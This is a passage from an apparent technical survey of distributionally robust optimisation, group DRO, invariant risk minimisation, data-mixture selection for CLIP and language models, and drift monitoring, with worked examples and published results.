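If the fraction of users who leave each round equals the error rate, a group's size settles at b_k/R_k, the number of newcomers per round divided by the error rate. With model A's error rates of 3% and 40%, and 1,000 newcomers per round in each group, the groups settle at about 33,300 and 2,500 users. The badly served group falls to 7% of the total, although it attracts as many newcomers as the other group.

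Retraining can make a tiny imbalance grow. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, half the users want the prediction −1 and half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance. Predicting 0 gives both groups the same loss, but this balance is unstable if the retention rate is exp(−R). If one group becomes slightly larger, each retraining moves the prediction closer to what that group wants, until the model fits only that group.

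Their remedy is DRO with a chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the importance weights and 1. They prove that if every group has a share of at least α_min, a set of radius (1/α_min − 1)² bounds the loss of every group. For α_min = 20%, the radius is 16. This is larger than necessary, since a group's weights never exceed 1/α_min and a radius of 1/α_min − 1, or 4, would already include every group. The worst case over the set has a form that developers can minimise by ordinary gradient descent:

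$$\min_\eta\ \ C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)^2\big]}+\eta$$

The constant C grows as α_min shrinks. Examples with a loss below η do not affect training, and those with a loss above η count more the higher their loss is.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that a single linear classifier could serve well, although the best linear classifier for either group alone was only 50% accurate on the other. The groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Under repeated ERM, random fluctuations eventually made the groups unequal, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%.

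They also trained ten autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, half with ERM and half with DRO, and varied the share of each dialect in the training data. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one of the systems, then rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into the retention formula. In the resulting simulation, DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, and slightly lowered both for the majority. The workers were not necessarily speakers of the dialect they typed, and nobody observed real users leaving over time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that DRO can improve service for a minority than that the predicted dynamics occur.

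### When the set is too flexible

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) raised a serious objection to f-divergence sets in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They proved that, in classification, training with these sets can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

Models A and C show why. When the rare group makes up 5% of the data, A is wrong on 4.85% of all examples and C on 6.7%. A developer who compared their errors on the worst fifth of the examples would choose A, just as with ERM. That fifth contains all of a model's errors, so the average is 4.85/20, or about 24%, for A and 33.5% for C. But the cap on the weights limits the rare group's share to 25%, and at that share C is more accurate, at 90.5% compared with 87.8%. For each model, the worst distribution in the set gathers its mistakes from both groups, regardless of what those examples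 have in common, so it is not a mixture of the two groups.

Hu and colleagues' first theorem covers every f-divergence set. If the loss counts errors and a model's worst-case error is below 100%, the model has a lower worst-case error than another exactly when it has a lower ordinary error. Two further theorems cover the smooth losses that networks train on in place of the error count. In the first, with unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO has a solution that makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the training distribution. The second covers limited data and a limited model with a single numerical output, such as a two-class classifier. In that case, any point where DRO training comes to rest is also a resting point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, which puts more emphasis on large errors. The steeper loss may make the classifier more sensitive to outliers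 without making it robust.

DRO can still change the result under the third theorem, because ERM with a steeper loss can produce a different classifier when the model cannot fit all the data. The model in Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation could not fit all the data. The objection is strongest for very flexible models and for developers who choose between finished models by their worst-case error rate.

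Hu and colleagues propose building assumptions about the structure of the shift into the set. If the weights can change only for whole groups, the worst mixture of the two groups contains only the rare one. Model A then has a worst-case error of 40% and model C has one of 20%, so the developer chooses C. This approach requires someone to define the groups.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, takes 𝒬 to be every mixture of m known groups. No mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst group alone, so the worst case is that group's loss:

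$$\max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,R_g(f)=\max_g R_g(f)$$

The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group and a training example from it, and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
3. Adjust the network to lower the loss on the example, in proportion to the group's weight.

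If the losses L_g of all the groups are available at once, the second step becomes

$$q_g\ \leftarrow\ \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Take two groups with equal weights, losses of 0.1 and 1.2, and a step size of 1. The new weight of the second group is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{1.2}}{0.5\,e^{0.1}+0.5\,e^{1.2}}=\frac{1.660}{0.553+1.660}\approx0.75$$

If the losses stay the same, the next two updates raise the weight to 0.90 and 0.96. In practice, training focuses on the second group, so its loss falls, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal. An earlier algorithm instead picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their algorithm adds less than 5% to training time. For convex losses, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps.

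They tested it on Waterbirds and CelebA, where the smallest groups are waterbirds on land and blond men, respectively. The table compares its worst-group accuracy on test images with that of ERM.

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
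| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard training, group DRO made no difference on CelebA. The network fitted almost every training image with or without it, so the worst-group training loss was close to zero, like the average. On Waterbirds, group DRO still gained 17 points, although Sagawa and colleagues summarise the two methods as performing similarly.

Strong regularisation, meaning a large penalty or early stopping, prevents the network from fitting every training example. ERM then fits the rare groups poorly because they barely affect the average loss, whereas group DRO still fits them well. With the penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO classified 97.5% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 35.7% for ERM. Average test accuracy with the penalty differed much less. Group DRO scored 96.6% on Waterbirds, where ERM scored 95.7%, and 93.5% on CelebA,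 where ERM scored 95.8%.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 images and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

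A simpler method is to sample every group equally often. In a separate comparison with more tuning, it came close to group DRO on both image datasets, with 88.0% against 91.4% on Waterbirds and 83.3% against 88.9% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. It gave too much weight to one rare group at the expense of the others, whereas group DRO changes its weights as the losses change. If the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights would give the same solution as DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

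### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, which can be expensive or impossible to obtain. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, uses a first model's mistakes in place of these labels. Developers train a model with ERM, then train a second model with extra weight on the training examples the first one got wrong. If the first model relies on the background, its mistakes will include many birds on the unusual background, as well as mislabelled and unusually difficult images.

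Later methods differ in how they guess the groups and in how many group labels they still use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, collected published worst-group accuracies, including results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nowhere | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
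| XRM with group DRO | Nowhere | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, to choose the model | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation data, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation data, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training data, and validation data to choose | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

Validation data are labelled examples that developers hold back from training to compare candidate models. XRM infers the groups without any group labels and then passes them to group DRO. The figures come from different research teams using different procedures, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Still, methods that don't use group labels for the training data now match group DRO on all three datasets.

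ProME has two stages. In the first, the network represents each image as a list of numbers and computes a typical representation, or prototype, for each class. An image's prototype margin is how much closer it is to its own class's prototype than to the other class's. ProME splits the training data at the median margin and trains the network to behave similarly on both halves. In the second stage, ProME freezes several saved versions of the network, refits the last layer of each on validation data, weighting all groups equally, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy.

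The split can only partly isolate the rare groups. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background, so even if all of them were in the low-margin half, they would make up only about 10% of it. Most of the improvement comes from the second stage. On Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the first stage, whose worst-group accuracies ranged from 69.0% to 81.2%. After refitting, all four were between 90.3% and 91.6%.

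The source of the data for refitting mattered much more. On Waterbirds, refitting on group-balanced training images gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, and refitting on validation images gave 92.5%. The difference was smaller on CelebA (87.6% and 89.4%), whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, compared with 56 in Waterbirds. When rare examples are very scarce, a few more with group labels can therefore help more than a better way of guessing the groups. A developer with no group labels could not use ProME's second stage.

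### Tables of records and survival times

The evidence for DRO is weaker on tabular data, such as census or credit records. Gardner and colleagues compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, using more than 340,000 configurations. Each dataset had four groups, usually defined by race and sex. Ensembles of decision trees, trained only for average performance, matched or exceeded the robust methods' worst-group accuracy on every dataset, apart from two differences that were not statistically significant. On three of the four largest datasets, the tree method XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO and chi-squared DRO. The robust methods all used neural networks because they train with gradients, which decision trees do not provide. On these datasets, therefore, using a better kind of model helped worst-group accuracy at least as much as using a robust objective.

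Tabular foundation models may remove this handicap. Developers train such a network in advance on a large collection of tables, many of them synthetic, and it then predicts further rows of a new table using labelled rows as context. Kim and colleagues found that one of these models, TabPFN, gave little attention weight to the relevant context when a row came from a rare group. In a simulation with two common and two rare groups, rows from the common groups put a median of 97% of their attention on examples from their own group, compared with 23% for rows from the rare groups. The researchers raised the rare-group figure to 56% by clustering the model's internal representations within each class, treating the clusters as groups, and using group DRO to adjust 8,320 parameters that control attention.

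On five standard tabular datasets, average worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, while XGBoost reached 46.0%. Fine-tuning the same model for average loss gave 48.0%, so additional training alone does not explain the gain. This does not directly contradict Gardner and colleagues' result, because Kim and colleagues defined groups by the label as well as a personal attribute. A model that neglects the rarer class scores badly on the groups in that class, so part of the gain may come from giving that class more weight. The improvement was smaller on ACS Income, a set of US census records, where average worst-group accuracy within states rose from 66.8% to 71.1%. In Massachusetts, it fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

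DRO is also weak when records contain errors, because an example with a high loss may belong to a neglected group or may be wrong, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Hashimoto and colleagues left this as an open problem. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, address it for models that predict how long patients will live. When the loss is a simple sum over examples, their method discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, then trains on the worst fraction α of the rest. With 1,000 examples, ε = 5% and α = 10%, it drops 50 examples and trains on the worst 95 of the remaining 950. Standard survival losses aren't simple sums because they compare patients with one another, so the researchers developed an algorithm that gradually adjusts two sets of weights, one for discarding examples and one for concentrating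 on the worst of the rest.

The researchers tested the method on METABRIC, a set of breast cancer records, after corrupting some survival times. They measured the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk. Random ranking would score 0.5. With linear models, the worst-group C-index was 0.613 for the new method, 0.574 for chi-squared DRO and 0.501 for a standard model. On a second dataset, FLC, the figures were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.618, a small difference given a standard deviation of about 0.04 between runs. If a rare group makes up less than the trimmed fraction ε of the data and has the highest losses, the method may discard the patients it should protect. In the main simulation, the rare group made up 8% of the data and the outliers 2%, so trimming 5% could not remove the whole group.

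### Relations that hold across environments

All these methods protect only against distributions in the chosen set. Suppose a developer has data from two hospitals and treats each hospital as a group. If a shortcut agrees with the diagnosis for 90% of patients in one hospital and 80% in the other, it agrees for at least 80% in every mixture of the two. Group DRO can therefore produce a model that relies on the shortcut, which may fail in a third hospital.

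Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), uses the difference between the hospitals as a warning. The idea comes from research on causality. A relation that reflects how the world works, such as that between a disease and its symptoms, should stay the same across environments, while one that depends on local circumstances will vary. IRM looks for a representation φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every environment at once. Wang and colleagues give the practical version of the objective as

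$$\sum_e R_e(\varphi,w)+\lambda\sum_e\Big\lVert\nabla_a R_e(\varphi,a\,w)\big|_{a=1}\Big\rVert^2$$

Here R_e is the risk in environment e, and a is a number that multiplies the classifier's output. If scaling the output slightly up or down would lower the risk in some environment, the gradient there is not zero, and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The standard demonstration uses coloured handwritten digits. Each image is labelled as a low or high digit, but 25% of the labels are wrong, so shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. A colour-only classifier with 85% confidence has an average logistic loss of 0.423, compared with 0.562 for a shape-only classifier with 75% confidence, so ERM selects the colour classifier. But the colour classifier is underconfident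 in the first environment and overconfident in the second, so its gradients are −0.087 and +0.087, while both gradients for the shape classifier are zero. The IRM objective is therefore lower for the shape classifier than for the colour classifier once λ exceeds about 19.

In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time. This is purely a frequency shift, because every combination of digit, colour and label also occurs in training. Wang and colleagues quote published test accuracies of 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM, the latter not far below the 75% maximum for a model that uses only shape.

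*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that this success depends on having enough environments. In the paper's linear model, IRM recovers the right classifier if there are more environments than shortcut features. With fewer, IRM can select a classifier that still uses shortcuts. Suppose two shortcut features have average values of 2 and 1 for sick patients in the first hospital, and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for healthy patients. Their sum averages 3 for sick patients in both hospitals, so it looks stable. In a third hospital where both averages are −1, the sum averages −2 for sick patients, and a classifier that relies on it would tend to label them healthy. Training data from a hospital where both averages are 3 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would average 6 there. Real images may contain hundreds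 of potential shortcuts, but few datasets cover that many environments.

Their result for nonlinear models is more damaging. A classifier can nearly satisfy the IRM objective on the training environments and still behave like an ordinary ERM classifier on inputs unlike those it was trained on. IRM can therefore fail badly when the test data differ from the training data, which is the case it was designed to handle.

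Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM, compared many methods experimentally in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, contains seven datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each model is trained on all but one of a dataset's domains and tested on the one left out. Earlier studies had tuned their methods in different ways, and some had used test data to choose settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same network and the same tuning budget, no method beat ERM by more than about one point on average.

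Later work has qualified this result but has not shown IRM to be a general solution. *SWAD* (Cha et al., 2021) improved on ERM across five of the DomainBed datasets by averaging the network's weights over the course of training, without searching for invariant relations. *OoD-Bench* (Ye et al., 2021) separated benchmarks where the new domain contains new kinds of input from those where familiar features occur in new combinations, and found that methods that did well on one kind of benchmark often did poorly on the other. Most of DomainBed's datasets are of the first kind. For example, a model trained on photographs and paintings may never have seen anything like a sketch. DomainBed's results for ERM are therefore weaker evidence about frequency shifts than about shifts that introduce new kinds of input.

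The evidence that invariance penalties help with frequency shifts is mixed. ProME's first stage includes the IRM penalty and another that discourages differences in loss between the two halves of the data. Before the last layer was refitted, removing both penalties lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.9% to 73.0%. After refitting, it was 90.7% without the penalties and 90.3% with them. EIIL, which infers environments and then trains for invariance across them, beat ERM on all three datasets in Wang and colleagues' comparison, by 4 points on Waterbirds and 36 on CelebA. But on the five tabular datasets in Kim and colleagues' comparison, EIIL's worst-group accuracy averaged 38.8%, about 6 points below that of an ordinary neural network.

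## Third view: choose broader and better-proportioned training data

The third view is to keep standard training and change the training data, whereas group DRO and invariant risk minimisation change what a model learns from a fixed set of examples. Adding examples of a rare group can directly raise accuracy on that group and make the model rely less on shortcuts. ProME's results on Waterbirds are consistent with this view, since extra labelled images mattered much more than the method of guessing the groups.

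### The cause of CLIP's robustness

The best-known evidence comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web and released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. A contrastive loss trains them to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption, and different outputs when the caption belongs to another image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", and picks the class whose phrase matches best.

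Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, but CLIP lost only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of this smaller loss: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of language in training, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss function. They compared models by effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy after a shift exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Earlier experiments had ruled out the number of images by showing that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

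To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained two copies of the same image network, one on this text with CLIP's method and the other on ordinary class labels. The two had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

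Another experiment kept a broad set of images but removed most of the language. The researchers trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

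Changing the test phrases raised effective robustness only when it lowered ordinary accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet's images, had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the distribution of training images was almost entirely responsible for the robustness.

This is good evidence against the other four explanations, but it doesn't show which property of the images matters. The Flickr photographs may differ from ImageNet's in subject and style as well as in variety. The best caption-trained model was also only 31.5% accurate on ImageNet, so the comparison with CLIP is valid only if the usual relation between ordinary and shifted accuracy holds for weak models.

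### Training images that resemble the test images

CLIP might do well on shifted test sets simply because its training data contain similar images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* using LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was up to 69% accurate on sketches with near-copies in its training data and about 35% accurate on those with no similar training image.

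To remove this advantage, the researchers found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test sketch and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to that sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of an ImageNet model with the same ordinary accuracy. Close resemblance therefore explained only a small part of the gain.

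However, deleting the sketches of dogs that resembled a test sketch left many sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used them to build classifiers that separate natural images, mostly photographs, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. One of the pruned training sets from 2023 turned out to contain at least 6.4% renditions. They then trained CLIP models on 57 million images with different shares of renditions:

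| Training images | Share of clear renditions | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | Almost none | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | About 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced with renditions | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them as models trained on the random sample. This gap stayed about the same as the number of natural training images grew from 4 million to 57 million. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. Training on the random sample gave most of the same gain, although that sample also contained many images that the classifiers could not place in either category. Including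 some renditions therefore seems to matter more than their exact share.

The two studies are compatible. CLIP needed sketches in its training data, but it could learn from sketches of other things rather than near-copies of the test sketches. The 2024 paper calls CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new domains an illusion, but the same result is encouraging for someone worried about frequency shifts, because the broader collection makes the shift much smaller. By the paper's less strict estimate, renditions make up about 14% of LAION and 1.2% of ImageNet's training set. A test set of only renditions therefore multiplies their share by about 7 for a model trained on LAION and by about 85 for one trained on ImageNet.

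Renditions also explain only part of CLIP's robustness. On shifted photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION.

### DoReMi

Developers of language models combine text from several sources, or domains, such as web pages, books and computer code, and choose what share of the tokens (words or pieces of words) each domain supplies. The Pile, a public dataset with 22 domains, has default shares that its makers chose by judgement. Other developers tuned the shares for the tasks they cared about, which could require training thousands of models.

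Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, proposed a cheaper method that uses group DRO to choose the data:

1. Train a small reference model on the existing proportions.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, treating each domain as a group, and record the domain weights at every step.
3. Average the weights over the whole run, sample a new training set in those proportions, and train a large model on it in the standard way.

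The proxy's objective compares its loss on each domain, ℓ_i(θ), with the reference model's loss on the same text:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\big[\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_i(\text{ref})\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the excess loss. Without the reference model, group DRO would concentrate on whichever domain was hardest to predict, even if more training could not help. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 4.0 on chat logs and 2.5 on encyclopaedia articles, while the reference model has losses of 3.9 and 2.0. The encyclopaedia has the higher excess loss, 0.5 compared with 0.1, even though its loss is lower, so there is more left to learn from it. If the two domains start with equal weights, one group DRO update with a step size of 1 raises the encyclopaedia's weight to about 0.60. The actual algorithm also sets each token's excess loss to zero if it is negative, and mixes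 in a small equal weight for every domain so that no weight reaches zero.

Xie and colleagues used a reference model and a proxy model, each with 280 million parameters, to choose the data for a model with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% as much computation as training the large one. On the Pile, the share of Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, rose from 11.2% to 60.6%. The share of PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, fell from 10.7% to 0.5%, and Wikipedia's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.

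The large model predicted text better than the baseline in all 22 domains, including those whose share of the training data had fallen. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher, and it reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Xie and colleagues suggest that domains with very predictable or nearly random text need few examples, so more of the training data can come from domains that also help with the others.

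They directly compared changing the objective with changing the data. At 1 billion parameters, the baseline had an average loss of 1.87 across domains. The proxy, trained with DRO, had a loss of 2.02, while a model of the same size trained normally on the proportions the proxy produced had a loss of 1.83. At 280 million parameters, DRO lowered the loss from 2.32 to 2.27, and normal training on the new proportions lowered it to 2.13. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the proxy's domain weights changed during training while the other model's proportions stayed fixed. It still supports the third view, since the same procedure was more useful for choosing data than for training a model.

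The weights were less stable than these results suggest. A proxy with 1 billion parameters gave more weight to a different collection of web text than the smaller proxy did. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with its weights had an average loss of 1.54, compared with 1.40 for the smaller proxy's weights and 1.64 for the baseline. On GLaM, a dataset with only eight domains, the first round of DoReMi did about as well as weighting every domain equally. A second round, starting from the first round's weights, matched proportions tuned on the evaluation tasks.

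### Later methods for choosing a mixture

More recent methods often predict the best mixture from many small training runs. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the common procedure, in which developers train small models on different mixtures, fit a regression that predicts performance from each domain's share of the data, and choose the mixture with the best predicted performance. Chen, Murray and colleagues developed their own version for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

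Chen and colleagues found that published methods differed in nearly every detail, often without giving reasons. RegMix, for example, trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each for 17 domains. Chen and colleagues tested how well small models' rankings of data mixtures matched those of models with 1 billion parameters. Models with 1 million parameters were much less reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.73, than models with at least 15 million, which had correlations above 0.89. The number of runs needed grew in proportion to the number of domains. *Olmix* uses three runs for each domain plus three more, or 75 runs for 24 domains, with 30 million parameters per model.

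It also deals with datasets that change during development. If web text, code and books are mixed in the ratio 6:3:1 and the developers add scientific papers, they can keep that ratio and recompute only the papers' share. In a test with five successive changes, ending with 64 domains, this took 74% fewer small runs than starting again each time and kept 95% of the benefit.

Models with 1 billion parameters performed 11.6% better on a set of downstream tasks when trained on the resulting mixture than when trained on each domain in proportion to its size. Slightly more recomputation raised the improvement to 12.0%, and models trained on the best mixture matched the baseline's final performance in about a third of the training steps. However, a domain's size is a poor guide to its usefulness, so this baseline is easier to beat than proportions chosen by experienced developers.

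A high average on chosen tasks is also a different goal from robustness to any mixture. DoReMi targets the domain with the largest excess loss, whereas Chen and colleagues minimise the average loss over 52 tasks in mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. Their objective does not prevent the model from doing badly on other tasks, or on a rare task that becomes common.

### Whether equal shares are best

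When the groups are known, an obvious choice is to give each an equal share of the training data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* examines whether this is necessary. It measures adjusted accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on all groups, which equals its accuracy on a test set where every group is equally common.

The theory describes two features, like the shape of a bird and its background. Shape always corresponds to the label, while background may or may not match it, which gives four groups. Each feature follows a bell curve whose centre depends on the bird or background, and the separability m measures how far apart the centres are relative to the spread. Training produces the linear classifier with the highest accuracy on the training mixture. If both classes are equally common and equally tied to their backgrounds, the classifier's accuracies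 on matching (+) and mismatched (−) backgrounds are

$$\text{Acc}_{\pm}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau\,m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, and τ is the importance of background relative to shape. With both separabilities equal to 2, the value that the study uses, different training mixtures give these results:

| Training examples with a matching background | τ | Accuracy, matching | Accuracy, mismatched | Adjusted accuracy |
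|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 64% | 0.1 | 93.9% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| 94% | 0.5 | 97.1% | 73.6% | 85.4% |

Equal shares give the highest adjusted accuracy in this theory, because the training mixture then matches the test mixture. But moving from 50% to 64% lowers it by only 0.3 points, since the gain on matching backgrounds offsets most of the loss on mismatched ones. The researchers calculated adjusted accuracy for 117,649 mixtures of the four groups, and the best tenth all scored about 91.8% or more. The same move from 50% to 64% lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points, so the case for unequal shares is weaker for a developer who has to protect every group.

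They also trained models on 343 mixtures for each of four datasets: variants of Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, and UrbanCars, which contains synthetic images of cars against different backgrounds. Many of the best mixtures were far from equal, and some scored higher than the equal mixture. A few of these higher scores could be luck, because the best of several hundred results tends to benefit from random variation.

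The researchers propose calculating which small change in the shares would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. This change often differs from moving straight towards equal shares. They tested it from three starting mixtures where the theory predicted a large difference, and the calculated change improved accuracy fastest on all four datasets. They deliberately chose favourable cases, so the results do not show how much a developer would gain from a typical starting point.

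In one of these cases, with 9,000 synthetic Waterbirds images, repeating rare examples until the groups were equal in size gave an adjusted accuracy of 76.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. Repeating examples to reach the calculated mixture gave 82.1% and 54.1%. The improvement is large, but accuracy on the worst group was still only slightly better than guessing between the two classes. The method also requires group labels and an estimate of how separable each feature is, which can be inaccurate when the data are noisy.

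### Scarce data and competing groups

A better mixture helps little if there are too few rare examples to fill it. Language-model developers often repeat small, high-quality collections, and earlier work found that repeating the same text up to about four times is nearly as useful as adding new text. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows that this repetition makes small experiments misleading.

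Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of medical text and plans to train on 8 billion tokens, of which 20% should be medical. The model will pass through the medical text 16 times. A trial with a sixteenth of the training budget would pass through it only once, so it would not reveal the harm from repetition. Zhou and colleagues therefore shrink the collection by the same factor. A trial that trains on 500 million tokens, with 20% drawn from a collection of 6.25 million medical tokens, again makes 16 passes through the medical text.

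They tested this by combining about 117 million tokens of Wikipedia articles with a large collection of web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, they predicted the best share of web text to within 10 percentage points from one trial that used about a sixteenth of the final budget and matched the number of repetitions. Without matching, the prediction was off by 85 points. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching made the prediction worse, increasing the error from 25 points to 55. Developers could also get an accurate prediction without matching, but only by running several longer trials, which used up to 94% of the final budget.

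In the unmatched trials, the best share of high-quality text fell as the training budget grew, because larger runs had to repeat the same text more often. A small trial can therefore overestimate how much of a large training run should come from a scarce source. Repeating that source also doesn't add kinds of example that it lacks.

Even when every group has plenty of examples, a fixed budget forces a choice between them. Suppose the error on each of two equally common groups falls in proportion to one over the square root of its number of training examples, and that one group has eight times the error of the other for the same number. With 10,000 examples, three ways of dividing them might give these errors:

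| Division (hard group / easy group) | Error on the hard group | Error on the easy group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 / 5,000 | 11.3% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| 8,000 / 2,000 | 8.9% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 9,846 / 154 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The 8,000/2,000 division has the lowest average error, while the last division has the lowest error on the worst group. Switching from the 8,000/2,000 division to the last one lowers error on the hard group by 0.9 points and raises error on the easy group by 5.8 points.

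This example assumes that learning about one group does not help with the other. In practice it often does, which is why DoReMi's 8-billion-parameter model could improve on all 22 domains at once. But when Xie and colleagues used proxy and final models of the same size, between 280 million and 1 billion parameters, an average of only 18 of the 22 domains improved. Adding a source can also dilute the benefit of a better one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and others in which models trained on a combination of image sources had effective robustness between those of models trained on each source alone.

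## Fourth view: monitor the deployed model and adapt it

Proponents of the fourth view think developers should keep checking the data a deployed model receives, and change the model or its outputs when the data change. They doubt that any training can prepare a model for every mixture of groups. A developer who divides a training budget between groups has to decide in advance which groups will matter, and the best division changes if one of them becomes more common after deployment. For example, a hospital may use the same model for years, during which influenza rises and falls with the seasons and an outbreak can begin in any week.

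### Testing whether two samples differ

A two-sample test measures the difference between two sets of examples, such as training inputs and recent inputs. It calculates the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. A monitor that raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5% will raise a false alarm in about 5% of tests where the distribution hasn't changed.

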